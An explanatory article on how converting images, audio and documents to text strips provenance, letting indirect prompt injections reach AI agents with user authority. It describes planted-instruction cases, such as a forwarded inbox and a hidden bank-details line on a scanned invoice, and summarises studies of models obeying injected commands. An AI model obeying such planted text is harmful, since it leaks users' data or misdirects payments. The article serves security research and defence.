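# How converting images, speech and documents to text hides their source from AI agents

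## Agents, planted instructions and the question of who is speaking

An AI agent is a system in which a language model reads inputs, plans and calls tools such as email, a browser or a payment service. Much of what people give agents starts as images or audio, such as photographed receipts, scanned contracts, screenshots and voice messages. Many agents send this material through a conversion stage, a component that turns an image, recording or document file into text for a later component. This stage usually preserves the words but often loses the record of who wrote them, where they appeared on the page and whether a person could see them. Without that record, an agent may mistake a stranger's sentence for a request from its user.

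### What reaches the model

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes an agent as ordinary software joined to one or more language models. The model breaks the user's task into steps, and a memory holds facts and a history of earlier actions. Some tools only fetch things, such as a search result or a file, while others change something, for example by sending an email or running a command. When asked to update a file, an agent works out the steps, calls a tool to read the file, writes the new content and calls another tool to save it. The model chooses each step based on what it has read so far, not from an order fixed in advance by a programmer, so anything it reads can affect what it does next.

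This arrangement has wide scope in current products. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across whatever apps the user connects.

At every step the model works from its context window, the material it can take in at one time. The window begins with a system prompt, in which the company running the application describes the agent's job and lists its tools. The user's message follows, then the model's replies and tool calls. Each call is followed by its result, such as a web page, an email or the contents of a file. Software outside the model assembles all this and gives each message a role. In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, the roles are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The user role covers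 input from end users, but OpenAI also calls it "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model".

A language model has only one input, a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or small units of image or sound), so the application has to join the messages end to end. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI explain that special tokens mark where one type of message stops and another begins. But those markers are part of the same sequence, and nothing in the model's architecture prevents a sentence in a tool result from steering the output as strongly as a sentence in the system prompt. Any difference in how the model treats the two comes from its training. Wallace and colleagues compare the situation to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine.

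### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that a model reads, so that it serves the planter instead of the user. Direct injection fits this definition a little loosely, because the instruction comes from the person typing to the application, who may be the user. For example, a visitor to a car dealer's chatbot might tell it to drop its rules and sell a car for a dollar. In an indirect injection, a third party puts the instruction inside material that the agent fetches or receives.

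Wallace and colleagues give an example of the indirect kind. A user asks an email assistant to read out the latest message. The message proposes a meeting time, then tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to an outside address. The assistant has a forwarding tool and complies. The user didn't ask for this, and the sender never had access to the user's account.

Files that a user uploads don't fit neatly into either definition, because the user supplies the file but someone else may have written all of it. The author is what matters for security, so a planted line in a supplier's scanned invoice is an indirect injection even though the user attached the scan. An application that classifies text only by who uploaded it will misclassify that line.

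Injection can do more harm when a model has tools. If a model can only produce text, a successful injection yields a misleading reply, which a person may still catch. An agent that can read private files and send messages can leak those files before anyone reads a reply. Kim and colleagues list cases in which attackers used injection to get into private code repositories, and others in which they exploited web agents to reach people's bank accounts. They also find a general trade-off between flexibility and security, because each extra data source, tool or permission gives an attacker another way in or something more to gain. The weakest attacker in their scheme is an outsider who can only leave text where an agent may find it, and they consider this attacker highly realistic.

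The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, keeps a list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. The latest edition, published in August, drew on hundreds of contributors and thousands of recorded incidents (OWASP, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, although it would not make the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would look the same if attackers had easier routes. The ranking is better evidence of what worries practitioners than of how often the attack succeeds.

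OWASP defines the risk broadly, as input from a legitimate user or an attacker that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. *AI 黑魔法（10）* (Vivian, 2026), part of a Taiwanese series on AI security, reports that the 2026 definition includes images, audio, video and input that the application may never display to the user. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* quotes the list as saying that the exposed surface is "everywhere a model reads untrusted input".

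Researchers usually measure these attacks by the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model carries out the planted instruction. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, someone who plants the instruction in 100 documents has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, if the trials are independent. The rate also covers only the attacks that the testers tried. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI reported that its latest models had saturated the robustness tests in common use, so those tests no longer show much about where the models fail. The company responded by training another model to search for new attacks.

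### Ranking the sources

One remedy is to give the model the provenance of each piece of content and a trust label for it. Provenance is the record of where the content came from and what has been done to it. For the supplier's invoice, it might state that the file arrived by email from an outside address, that the page was a photograph, and that a particular program read the characters off it. A person or a rule uses this record to assign the trust label, a machine-readable mark of how far the content may influence an agent's actions. The invoice's label might allow the agent to use the amounts and dates but not to follow any request in the text.

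Message roles are crude trust labels that give very little information about where text came from. The tool role shows that text came through a program, but not who wrote it. A user's own notes and a stranger's web page can both arrive as tool results.

Wallace and colleagues turned the roles into an explicit rule, the instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own earlier outputs, and tool results last. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only when it agrees with the aims of the higher-ranking ones. An instruction that is unrelated to those aims fails this test even if it doesn't contradict them. If the system prompt sets up a car sales bot and the user asks it to speak Spanish, it should speak Spanish. If the user tells the same bot to become a gardening helper, it should ignore the instruction if it can, and refuse if it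 cannot otherwise proceed.

Wallace and colleagues rejected a general ban on instructions from low-ranking sources. A ban would be simpler, but it would badly damage the model's ability to follow instructions at all. Their first version still came close to a ban for web pages and tool results, because they built the training data on the assumption that any instruction appearing there was illegitimate.

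Later work has added levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five and treats the hierarchy as a lattice, a mathematical ordering of levels. Under its "no write up" constraint, material at a lower level may not alter anything at a higher level, so tool results must not override the platform's safety rules.

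OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* says that quoted text, images, audio, file attachments and tool outputs "have no authority by default", so the model should treat any instructions inside them as information. "Unquoted plain text in system, developer, and user messages" has the same level of authority as the message that contains it. Someone with authority can also delegate it to such content. For example, a programmer who asks a coding agent to add a feature presumably wants it to respect the project's instruction files. OpenAI expects the model to use judgement here, trusting an instruction file in the working directory more than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and not trusting a random web page at all. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask.

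These are statements of intent, and OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that its models in use do not yet fully follow it. The company has since replaced the text. Its announcement of 29 October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a version organised around five values, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes a new section on how models should handle memories, earlier conversations and context from tools. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. That judgement covers the document as a whole, and the wording about images and attachments quoted here comes from the 2025 version.

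### Two ways to read a picture

An agent can follow a rule that gives images no authority only if the content is marked as coming from an image. Whether the content is marked depends on the agent's design.

In a cascaded pipeline, a separate converter produces text and a language model reads only that text. If a customer sends a photograph of an invoice, optical character recognition (OCR) software converts the characters in the image to text, and the application places that text, but not the photograph, in the model's context window. If the customer sends a voice message, speech recognition software transcribes it, and the model receives only the transcript.

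A native multimodal model takes in pixels or sound directly, without a separate text transcript. When the application passes along a photograph, the system encodes it as image tokens, placed alongside the text tokens in the sequence. The model can still obey words it reads in the picture, but the input at least shows that they were in a picture.

Many real systems fall somewhere in between. Vivian describes some that pass the image directly to a vision model, some that extract text or run OCR first, and some that send the image, recognised text, file name and other stored details together. An agent built on a native model may also call a text-extraction tool when a document is long. So the model's name is not enough to tell which design is used for a given file.

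Suppose the footer of that invoice contains a sentence, written by a stranger, that tells the reader to do something the user never asked for. Under the October 2025 rules, the sentence has no authority if the photograph goes into the user's message as an image, or if an OCR tool returns the text as a tool result. But an application may instead run OCR in the background and paste the resulting string, without quotation marks, into the user's message beneath the words "please process this". The footer is then unquoted plain text in a user message, and on a literal reading of the rules it has the same authority as the user's own request, even though its author and wording haven't changed.

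OpenAI foresaw part of this problem and advises developers to put outside material in blocks marked as untrusted, or in a structured format such as JSON. For applications that do neither, it asks the model to infer where pasted material begins and ends, to treat it as if it were quoted, and to check with the user before any step that could have serious consequences. In one of its examples, the postscript to a pasted article on productivity asks the assistant to search the user's mail for identity numbers and send them elsewhere. A careful model can spot that request because it has nothing to do with productivity. A planted request on an invoice to pay into a different account is much harder to spot, because invoices normally contain payment instructions.

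Better training does not remove this difficulty and may make it worse. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that developers train models to give more weight to text under a privileged role, so if software wrongly assigns that role to an attacker's text, the training works in the attacker's favour. A model that follows the hierarchy more faithfully therefore depends more on the software that assigns the roles. When a converter returns only a string, that software may have no way to distinguish the user's words from the footer of somebody else's invoice.

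## What OCR, transcription and captioning discard

Converters usually compute much more than the text they return. An OCR program has to locate a word on the page before it can read it, and speech recognition software calculates a probability for each piece of text it writes. Much of this information reaches an output file, but the line or two of code that then converts the output to plain text for a language model tends to discard it.

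### OCR and document parsers

An OCR program takes in a grid of pixels, separates text from pictures and blank space, splits the text into lines, and estimates which characters each line contains. By the time it outputs a word, it has a bounding box (a rectangle around the word), a confidence score and often an estimate of the type size.

hOCR is one of two open formats that preserve these details. It embeds them invisibly in ordinary HTML. According to hocr-tools, a set of programs for working with hOCR files, this keeps the text and the recognition data together through editing. An hOCR file nests words in lines, paragraphs, columns and pages. Each of these can have a box, given as four pixel coordinates, and the file can also record confidence, font name and font size. According to *The hOCR Microformat*, the format was created partly because existing ones often forced developers to use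 one format for intermediate results and another for final output.

Libraries use the other format, ALTO, for digitised books and newspapers. According to the Library of Congress' *ALTO Technical Metadata for Optical Character Recognition (OCR)*, an ALTO file first describes the source image and the processing, then lists text styles, then gives the layout. The layout separates the margins of each page from the printed area, which helps distinguish a footer from the body of a letter. The metadata organisation Dublin Core says in its summary that each word has its own coordinates and OCR confidence.

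Newer document parsers handle web pages, slides and word-processor files as well as scans. Docling, an open-source parser, builds the same kind of structured record for each. It can attach a provenance item to each piece of text, described in its documentation as a "lightweight pointer back into the original document". The item contains a page number, a bounding box and a range of character positions. A separate entry for the whole file holds its name, its type, a number computed from its contents and, optionally, its web address. Each piece of text also belongs to a content layer, and one of the layers is "invisible".

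"Provenance" has a narrower meaning in Docling than in security research. Docling's provenance item records where text appeared in the document, not who wrote it or who sent the file. The format also has no dedicated field for the software's confidence in recognised text, so a developer who moves from hOCR to Docling gains a content layer but may lose the confidence scores.

### Speech recognition

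Speech recognition software computes the most probable sequence of words for a waveform. Whisper, a widely used OpenAI model, can return its transcript in segments. OpenAI's *Transcriptions* lists the fields for each segment, including the start and end times, text, average log probability, compression ratio and no-speech probability.

The average log probability measures the model's confidence. In a sample record from OpenAI's *Create transcription*, a 3.3-second clip scores −0.286. Taking the exponential gives 0.75, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. OpenAI advises treating a segment as failed if the score falls below −1, equivalent to an average probability of about 0.37. The compression ratio helps detect repetition. A speech model sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase, and repetitive text compresses well, so a ratio above 2.4 is a warning.

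The no-speech probability should help catch words that the model produced when nobody was speaking. But OpenAI tells developers to treat a segment as silent if this value is above 1.0 and the average log probability is below −1. No probability can exceed 1, so the rule as printed never applies, and a developer who copied it would have no working check for these words.

None of these fields identifies a speaker. Identifying speakers requires diarisation, which divides a recording by voice. OpenAI's diarising model, gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize, labels speakers A, B and so on. If a developer supplies short clips of up to four known people, the model labels those people by name.

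OpenAI's newer transcription model returns less information than the models it replaces. OpenAI's *Speech to text* recommends gpt-transcribe for recorded speech, which returns only the text, the languages it detected and billing data. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) says that some older features, including timestamps and speaker labels, have no drop-in replacement. On 26 February 2027, OpenAI will shut down the hosted Whisper model, the diarising model and the two models that can return a log probability for each token. It names gpt-transcribe and its live counterpart as the replacements for all of them. Unless the company adds fields before then, developers who follow its advice will lose timestamps, speaker labels and confidence scores.

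This is a choice about the interface, not a limit of speech recognition. Other hosts of Whisper pass on different amounts of its output. The cloud company Cloudflare documents fields for segment times, average log probability and no-speech probability. The communications company Telnyx returns only text from its Whisper models, whatever format the developer requests. OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one interface, makes the confidence, channel and speaker fields optional, so an application built on it cannot rely on them.

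### Captioning

A typical captioning model cuts an image into small patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and generates a description one token at a time. Each token depends on all the patches and on the tokens already written. If the caption describes a van outside a closed shop, the word "closed" may come from the shutters, the dark windows and a sign in the door, or partly from how such scenes usually look in the training data.

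OCR copies text, so each word it outputs corresponds to a rectangle of pixels, but a caption is a new sentence, and what it states may not appear in any one part of the image. This matters most when the image includes writing. The captioning model may quote a poster, paraphrase it or state its claim as a fact about the scene. In the last case, the caption combines the poster author's words with the model's own without marking which are which.

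In Docling's format, a picture description has its text, an optional confidence score and an optional field for the model that created it. The only bounding box is for the picture as a whole. The creator field can identify the model that wrote the description, but not who wrote a sign shown in the picture.

### Flattening the record

Flattening means replacing a structured record with its text. It often begins with the converter's own export function. The first example in Docling's *Document converter* converts a PDF and prints it as Markdown, which has notation for headings, lists and tables but no standard place for coordinates or confidence scores.

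The hOCR format has an equivalent step. The Internet Archive produces hOCR files for the items that people upload, with a box and a confidence score for each word. One of the programs in archive-hocr-tools converts these files to plain text and discards any word below a fixed confidence level. The plain text doesn't include the scores, so a word that barely passed looks the same as one with a very high score.

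Other tools convert several kinds of media to text. MarkItDown turns PDFs, office files, images, web pages and audio into Markdown, and can do so on demand for a chat application such as Claude Desktop (Pozo Ramos, *Python MarkItDown*). A paragraph from a voice message and one from a contract can then reach an AI agent in the same format.

More information can be lost when the application adds the text to a prompt. LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, represents a document as text plus a dictionary of metadata, where a careful parser might put the sender or page number. One of its functions joins a list of documents into a single string for the prompt. According to DataStax's *create_stuff_documents_chain*, a hosted copy of the reference page, the default template includes only the text, so any metadata kept during conversion is left out of the prompt unless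 the developer writes a template that includes it.

The example in LangChain's *create_stuff_documents_chain* also puts the joined documents in the system message. Those documents are harmless notes about people's favourite colours, but a developer who copies the pattern gives outside documents the highest-ranking role. The function is now in LangChain's "classic" package, so it is better evidence about existing applications than about new ones.

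The sample code in OpenAI's *Speech to text* guide similarly transcribes a recording and, to correct misspelt product names, sends the transcript to a language model as the entire user message. The Ruby version goes further and appends the transcript to the developer's instruction in a single string. Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, such a transcript has the user's authority. The sample carries little risk because the model has no tools, so the worst it can do is return a badly corrected transcript. In an agent that can send email, the same code would let anyone on the recording give the agent instructions with the user's authority.

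These losses are avoidable. A parser from LlamaIndex returns Markdown along with bounding boxes, confidence scores and the start and end positions of each item in the text. An application can therefore have both readable text and a record of where it came from, but it still has to pass that record on to the agent.

### The four losses on one invoice

Converting a source to text removes information about origin (who wrote the words and how they arrived), position (where they appeared in the source), visibility (whether a person would have noticed them) and certainty (how likely the converter is to have read them correctly). An application can keep one of these and lose another. For instance, a transcript with timestamps but no speaker labels keeps position but loses origin.

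Suppose a supplier emails a one-page scanned invoice to a company's accounts agent, which can read mail and schedule payments. The page is A4, scanned at 300 dots per inch, so it measures 2,480 by 3,508 pixels. The values below are invented, but a mail system and an hOCR file can store all of them. Each box is given by the coordinates of its top left and bottom right corners, and confidence is out of 100.

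| Full record | Flattened string |
|---|---|
| Attachment to an email from outside the company; one scanned page | Nothing |
| "Invoice 2291"; box (240, 310) to (520, 356); 11 point; confidence 97 | Invoice 2291 |
| "Total due 4,180.00"; box (1500, 2400) to (2010, 2446); 11 point; confidence 95 | Total due 4,180.00 |
| "Approved", in handwriting; box (1620, 2910) to (2050, 3020); no type size; confidence 58 | Approved |
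| A sentence giving new bank details; box (240, 3390) to (1250, 3407); 4 point; confidence 81 | The same sentence, on a line of its own |

The sentence about bank details was at the bottom of the page, almost 1,000 pixels below the total. In the string it is two lines below the total and looks like part of the payment terms. It was in 4-point type, which is about 1.4 millimetres high on paper, and a clerk checking the invoice could easily have missed it. The string doesn't record type size, so the model can't tell from it that the sentence was smaller than the rest of the text.

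The score of 58 for "Approved" means that the OCR reading was close to a guess, and the scrawl may have been a different word. The flattened string drops the score, so "Approved" looks as certain as the invoice number and could lead an accounts agent to release a payment.

Even the full record may not show whether a person looking at the page could see the text. Type size is only a hint, because large letters can be too pale to notice. A PDF can also store text that never appears on the page, and a program that reads the stored text instead of the pixels will pick it up.

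Origin is harder to preserve than the other three, because the OCR program never receives it. The pixels don't prove whether a manager, the supplier or someone else wrote "Approved". The best evidence is the sender's address, which the mail system has but the converter doesn't. A better OCR format could therefore preserve position and certainty but not supply the origin, so the application has to keep that with the file from the moment the email arrives.

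### Why no later component can recover the source

Write *c* for the words on the page and *s* for their source. Flattening is then a function *f* that keeps the words and drops the source:

*f*(*c*, *s*) = *c*

If a user and a stranger write the same words, the outputs are identical:

*f*(*c*, user) = *f*(*c*, stranger) = *c*

Now let *g* be any later component that tries to work out the source, such as a filter, a second language model or the agent itself. It receives the same input in both cases, so

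*g*(*f*(*c*, user)) = *g*(*f*(*c*, stranger))

One of the two answers must be wrong. In mathematical terms *f* is many-to-one, so it has no inverse.

Letting *g* answer at random does not help. If it attributes the string to the user with probability *p*, it is wrong with probability *p* when a stranger wrote the words and 1 − *p* when the user did. These error rates add up to 1 for any *p*, as with a coin toss. A larger model or better training can change *p*, but that lowers one error rate and raises the other. The same argument applies to position, visibility and certainty, since flattening maps different values of each to the same string.

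The argument applies only when a component has only the string to go on. A component that can still open the scan or look up the email has other evidence and may well get the answer right.

It also doesn't rule out good guesses. Most text that strangers write looks nothing like a user's request, and a model can exploit the difference. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the user wrote *c* are

P(user | *c*) / P(stranger | *c*) = [P(*c* | user) / P(*c* | stranger)] × [P(user) / P(stranger)]

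The first factor on the right measures how much more likely a user is to produce those words than a stranger is. For a news article it is tiny, so the model can safely treat the text as outside material. But an attacker chooses *c* and can pick words that a user might well have typed, such as a note about changed bank details. Guessing the source from content therefore works well when text from different sources is mixed by accident, and worst when an attacker has thought about what the user would write.

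### Schwarz's account of inherited trust

This loss becomes a security problem when a later component accepts an earlier component's output without checking it, which Schwarz (2025) calls trust inheritance in *Unvalidated Trust*. Schwarz, an independent researcher, sorts 41 risk patterns into seven classes by mechanism. One class, modality bridging, covers instructions that cross from images, audio or raw data into text.

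In his account, an OCR program extracts text from an image, and the text enters the same pipeline as the user's typed input. The pipeline runs no checks specific to images and doesn't retain where the text came from. He describes speech similarly, but adds that an application may generate speech itself and then pass it to its own speech recognition software. If the developer assumes that anything from inside the application is safe, the transcript may escape the checks that outside audio would face.

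The evidence behind these accounts is thin. All of the tests used only text. For OCR, Schwarz gave the models text that an OCR program would plausibly have produced. Nine of the 41 patterns, including the one for audio, have no empirical test. The OCR pattern counts as tested, but the paper reports only two qualitative demonstrations of it and gives no rates. In one, the model answered a harmless request without mentioning that the request supposedly came from an image. In the other, the model transcribed and quoted a token that resembled a command, and in some trials its reply drifted towards the language of instructions.

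Typed text is a fair substitute for an image if the pipeline passes on only a string, because a typed copy of that string in the same place in the prompt is exactly the same input. The method cannot show how often real pipelines treat OCR text as user input, because the tester made that choice, or whether an OCR program would have read the planted words correctly. The sample code from LangChain and OpenAI is better evidence that developers have been shown how to build pipelines this way, although it doesn't show how many did.

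Another test in the paper comes closer to measuring inherited trust. Schwarz gave three commercial models a harmless sentence in Base64, an encoding that writes data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols, and counted how often they went beyond decoding it. When he presented the task as a riddle, DeepSeek's model did so in 35 of 100 trials, GPT-4o in 24 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 8. When he presented the same string as a code analysis task, none of the models did so in 300 trials. So the request around converted text can affect whether a model treats the text as material to examine or as something to act on. The tests date from August and September 2025, and newer models have replaced all three, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

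## Why the same words carry more weight as text

Models that accept both text and images are usually more likely to obey an instruction in text than the same instruction in a picture. This difference, called the modality gap, also exists for sound. Converting an image to text can therefore make a model more likely to obey its instructions, as well as hide their source. Two studies from autumn 2026 measured the gap by changing the format while keeping the words the same. One also ran page images through OCR and counted how often a model obeyed the resulting text.

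### The same instruction in two formats

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) first tested 21 pairs of harmless instructions that no single reply could satisfy, such as to answer in French and to answer in German. The model received one instruction as text and the other as an image of text, with the same framing and no system prompt. The researchers swapped the formats and the order and repeated each combination five times, for 420 queries to each of six models. All six favoured the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the text about twice as often as the image, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often.

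When the models received only one instruction, they followed it nearly every time, whether it came as text or as an image, so they could read the images and act on them. But with scores this close to the maximum, a small difference in how clearly the models read the two formats might not show up.

Zhang and colleagues then tested planted instructions on two benchmarks. In DirectInject, a user supplies a document, such as an email or a CV, and asks for a summary and some facts from it. The middle of the document contains an instruction to make an unrelated tool call, such as a money transfer. The attack succeeds if the model calls that tool, even with the wrong details. In AgentDojo, an agent does tasks in simulated banking, office, travel and chat systems, and the planted text arrives in a tool result. The attack succeeds only if the agent completes the attacker's goal exactly.

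Presenting the untrusted text as an image rather than as plain text never raised the attack success rate across ten models and seven fixed attack templates. On DirectInject, the rate fell from 75 per cent to zero for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100 to 64.3 per cent for Grok 4.3. On AgentDojo, it fell from 83.1 to 41.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The strongest models had little room for improvement. GPT-5.5, for example, made none of the planted calls on DirectInject in either format.

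The researchers repeated the DirectInject test with synthetic speech in place of images, and gave the models no transcript. The attack success rate fell from 27.3 per cent with text to 1.3 per cent with speech for GPT-Audio-Mini, and from 50.5 to 15.8 per cent for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, so the gap is not limited to images. The 50.5 per cent figure is probably too low, because the provider's interface rejected one of the seven templates before the text reached the model.

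Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, gave six models 191 English documents, as text or as page images, each with a question about it. They told the models in the system prompt to treat the document as untrusted, and marked where it began and ended. The planted commands asked the model to append a marker to its answer, put the answer in a set format with the marker, or replace the answer with a fixed phrase. None of the commands involved tools, so the study measures obedience and not damage. The table gives the attack success rates, with text first and images second.

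| Model | Append (%) | Format (%) | Replace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78 → 5.01 | 71.72 → 11.35 | 98.73 → 77.96 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.95 → 0.00 | 72.12 → 0.00 | 29.53 → 1.12 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2.46 → 0.00 | 5.11 → 0.00 | 0.93 → 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97 → 47.27 | 97.85 → 59.79 | 30.57 → 0.24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65.10 → 4.48 | 61.63 → 1.92 | 0.24 → 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 64.87 → 0.61 | 89.26 → 6.69 | 3.60 → 0.00 |

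Every model obeyed the append and format commands less often when they came from images. But Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, still replaced its answer in 77.96 per cent of the image trials. Gemini almost never replaced its answer in response to an image, but it obeyed the format command more than half the time. A model's resistance to one kind of command does not reliably predict its resistance to another, and an average over all three commands would hide both models' weaknesses.

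Poor reading of the pages does not explain the gap. On the 46 documents where Qwen had answered the question perfectly in both formats, Liu and colleagues found that it still obeyed the append command in 72.39 per cent of text trials but 3.37 per cent of image trials.

### What happens when OCR turns the page into text

Liu and colleagues tested the OCR step with Qwen3-VL-8B. They ran OCR on page images containing append and format commands and gave the model the transcript instead of the picture. They could score 89 documents in every condition.

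Qwen carried out the planted command in 70.96 per cent of cases when it received the original text, 41.80 per cent when it received the OCR transcript, and 1.11 per cent when it received the page image. With the same page and the same model, replacing the image with its transcript made Qwen about 38 times as likely to carry out the command. That increase was 58 per cent of the difference between the rates for the image and the original text.

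Qwen followed the planted commands less often in the transcripts than in the original text, possibly because the transcripts contained recognition errors. When the researchers corrected the errors inside the planted command, Qwen reproduced the attacker's exact string more often, by 14.44 percentage points. But the share of cases in which it carried out the operation at all rose by only 3.33 points, too little to distinguish from no change. Misread characters therefore mostly corrupt the details of an attack and do little to prevent the attempt. Most of the gap between the transcripts and the original text remains unexplained, though errors or layout changes elsewhere in the document may contribute.

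OCR errors are a weak defence, and better OCR could help an attacker who needs the model to copy something exactly, such as an account number. Type size can also affect whether a model obeys, and OCR removes differences in size. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, found that models complied far less often with requests printed in 6-pixel type than with those in type of 10 pixels or more.

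Qwen was told throughout that the document was untrusted and where it began and ended. It still followed 41.80 per cent of the commands in the transcripts, so the result doesn't depend on mistaking the document for the user's message. If an application pastes OCR output into the user's message, the model may also make that mistake, and the rate would presumably be higher, but neither study measured the two effects together.

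The factor of 38 is no guide to other systems. The OCR comparison covers one model with about eight billion parameters, 89 documents and two harmless commands, the ones for which Qwen's gap was widest. Qwen already obeyed most replacement commands in images, so OCR had much less room to make that attack worse. Presentation also matters. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues put a reworded command on a page of its own, and Qwen appended the attacker's exact text in more than half of the image trials. The direction of the effect has broader support, because all six models in the study obeyed the two harmless commands more often as text.

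Studies of conflicting facts offer a partial parallel for speech. In *When Audio and Text Disagree* (2025), one audio model's accuracy on questions about recordings fell from 87.8 to 1.7 per cent when a written description contradicted the sound. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) gave models a spoken sentence and a written version with one detail changed, and told them to trust what they heard. Gemini 2.0 Flash still followed the false text in 16.6 per cent of trials, and GPT-4o in 23.2 per cent. The spoken words had more influence once they were transcribed. When Billa replaced the recording with an accurate transcript, so that both versions were text, the models followed the false version in only 1.6 and 0.9 per cent of trials.

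The benefit did not appear when the model had to write the transcript itself. Transcribing the recording before answering raised Gemini's reliance on the false text from 19 to 33 per cent. These were older models choosing between two statements of fact, so Billa's results are weak evidence of how often a current model would obey a spoken command.

### Reading without obeying

A model may ignore a command in an image because it can't read it, or because it reads it and answers the user anyway. Liu and colleagues tried to tell these two causes apart in three models. They asked each model to transcribe the planted passage without acting on it and, separately, to identify the operation it called for and the exact target. They compared the results with how often the model obeyed the command while answering the original question.

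Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly identified more than 90 per cent of the append and format commands in images, but carried out only 37.78 per cent of the append commands and 57.78 per cent of the format commands. GPT-5-nano identified more than half of each and carried out none. Qwen transcribed about two thirds of the append commands and carried out none.

Qwen's transcription scores for text were close to zero because the model obeyed the commands instead of copying them. When the researchers asked it to transcribe replacement commands, it carried out the command in 89 of 90 replies. A low score on such a test can therefore mean that the model read the command correctly and obeyed it.

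The researchers also kept the page the same but had the user either prohibit the operation in the document or permit it without repeating what it was. With permission, Gemini carried out the command every time, in both text and images. Qwen also followed append and format commands in images much more often. GPT-5-nano carried out nearly every command in text but still far fewer in images.

A model gives less weight to words in a picture, which is roughly how it should behave under the instruction hierarchy. But the model has no record of who wrote the words, so the modality gap works like a trust label based on file format. The model may be as reluctant to follow a user's photographed list of handwritten instructions as it is to follow a line that a stranger planted in an invoice.

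### How a command spreads across a page

Qwen's weights are public, so Liu and colleagues could examine its internals. A language model represents each position in its input as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates layer by layer. At each layer, a mechanism called attention lets one position draw on information from others. For images, a separate component called a vision encoder first turns patches of the image into visual tokens for the language model.

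The researchers started with activation patching, which transfers activations from one run of a model to another. They ran Qwen on a document with a command, and again on the same document with a neutral description in its place. At the positions of the planted passage, *A*, they calculated

δ = *h*(command) − *h*(neutral)

where *h* is the activation at those positions. They then added δ to the neutral run. Qwen began to carry out the operation, although the document it was reading contained no command. This worked for all three operations and in both formats, but more weakly for images. Random changes of the same size did not produce the operations, and neither did adding δ at other positions. So the activations at *A* do help cause the behaviour.

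Next, the researchers tested whether those activations also determine details such as which code Qwen uses. They put two random codes in a document, tied the command to one of them, and then swapped in activations from a run in which the command was tied to the other. Qwen switched to the other code in just over half of the append trials with text, but did not switch with images. A simple classifier could still identify the right code from the activations at the image of the command with 98.44 per cent accuracy, but Qwen was getting the code from somewhere else on the page.

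To find where the model picks up the command, Liu and colleagues blocked attention from every other position to the command's positions in all 36 layers. Exact success on the append command fell from 90.63 per cent to zero for text, but only from 53.13 to 46.88 per cent for images. For images, it reached zero when they blocked the whole page that contained the command. The format command followed the same pattern.

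The difference arises because the vision encoder mixes information across the page before the language model receives any of it. The researchers confirmed this by blocking the command's region and replacing the visual tokens for the rest of the page with tokens from a clean copy, after which the model stopped following the command. When they instead used tokens from a page tied to the other code, the model output that code.

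A text command therefore stays at its own positions, where software could in principle block it. In an image, blocking the visual tokens that cover a suspicious footer would leave usable copies of the command in tokens elsewhere on the page. To remove the command, an application would probably have to blank out the pixels before the image reaches the encoder. Any scheme that attaches a trust label to part of an encoded page has the same problem. These experiments used a single model, and other vision encoders may spread information differently.

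### Training as the likely cause

Zhang and colleagues think text carries more weight because of how companies train models. A model first learns to predict text. In a later stage, instruction training, it learns to carry out requests, most of which are written. Images mostly appear as things to describe or answer questions about, and recordings as things to transcribe. A model trained this way would learn to follow written commands but treat other inputs as content to work on.

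Older evidence fits this account. In *Text as Images*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2023) printed questions about pictures in the pictures themselves. On a set of general-knowledge questions about photographs, the score of the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, fell from 61.27 per cent to 0.38 per cent. The researchers then trained a similar model on data that included about 846,000 examples with printed instructions, and it scored 54.76 per cent on the printed questions. But LLaVA also misread many of the words, which caused part of its drop in score.

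Zhang and colleagues compared four open-weight models before and after instruction training. For Qwen3.5-9B, the attack success rate on DirectInject rose from 2.4 to 69.0 per cent for text and from zero to 4.8 per cent for images. For the smaller of two InternVL3.5 models, it rose from 14.3 to 90.5 per cent for text and stayed at zero for images. Instruction training seems to widen the gap between text and images, but the larger InternVL3.5 model already had a gap before that training, when it obeyed 50.0 per cent of the text attacks and 2.4 per cent of the image attacks. The comparison shows only a correlation, since the two released versions of a model can differ in other ways.

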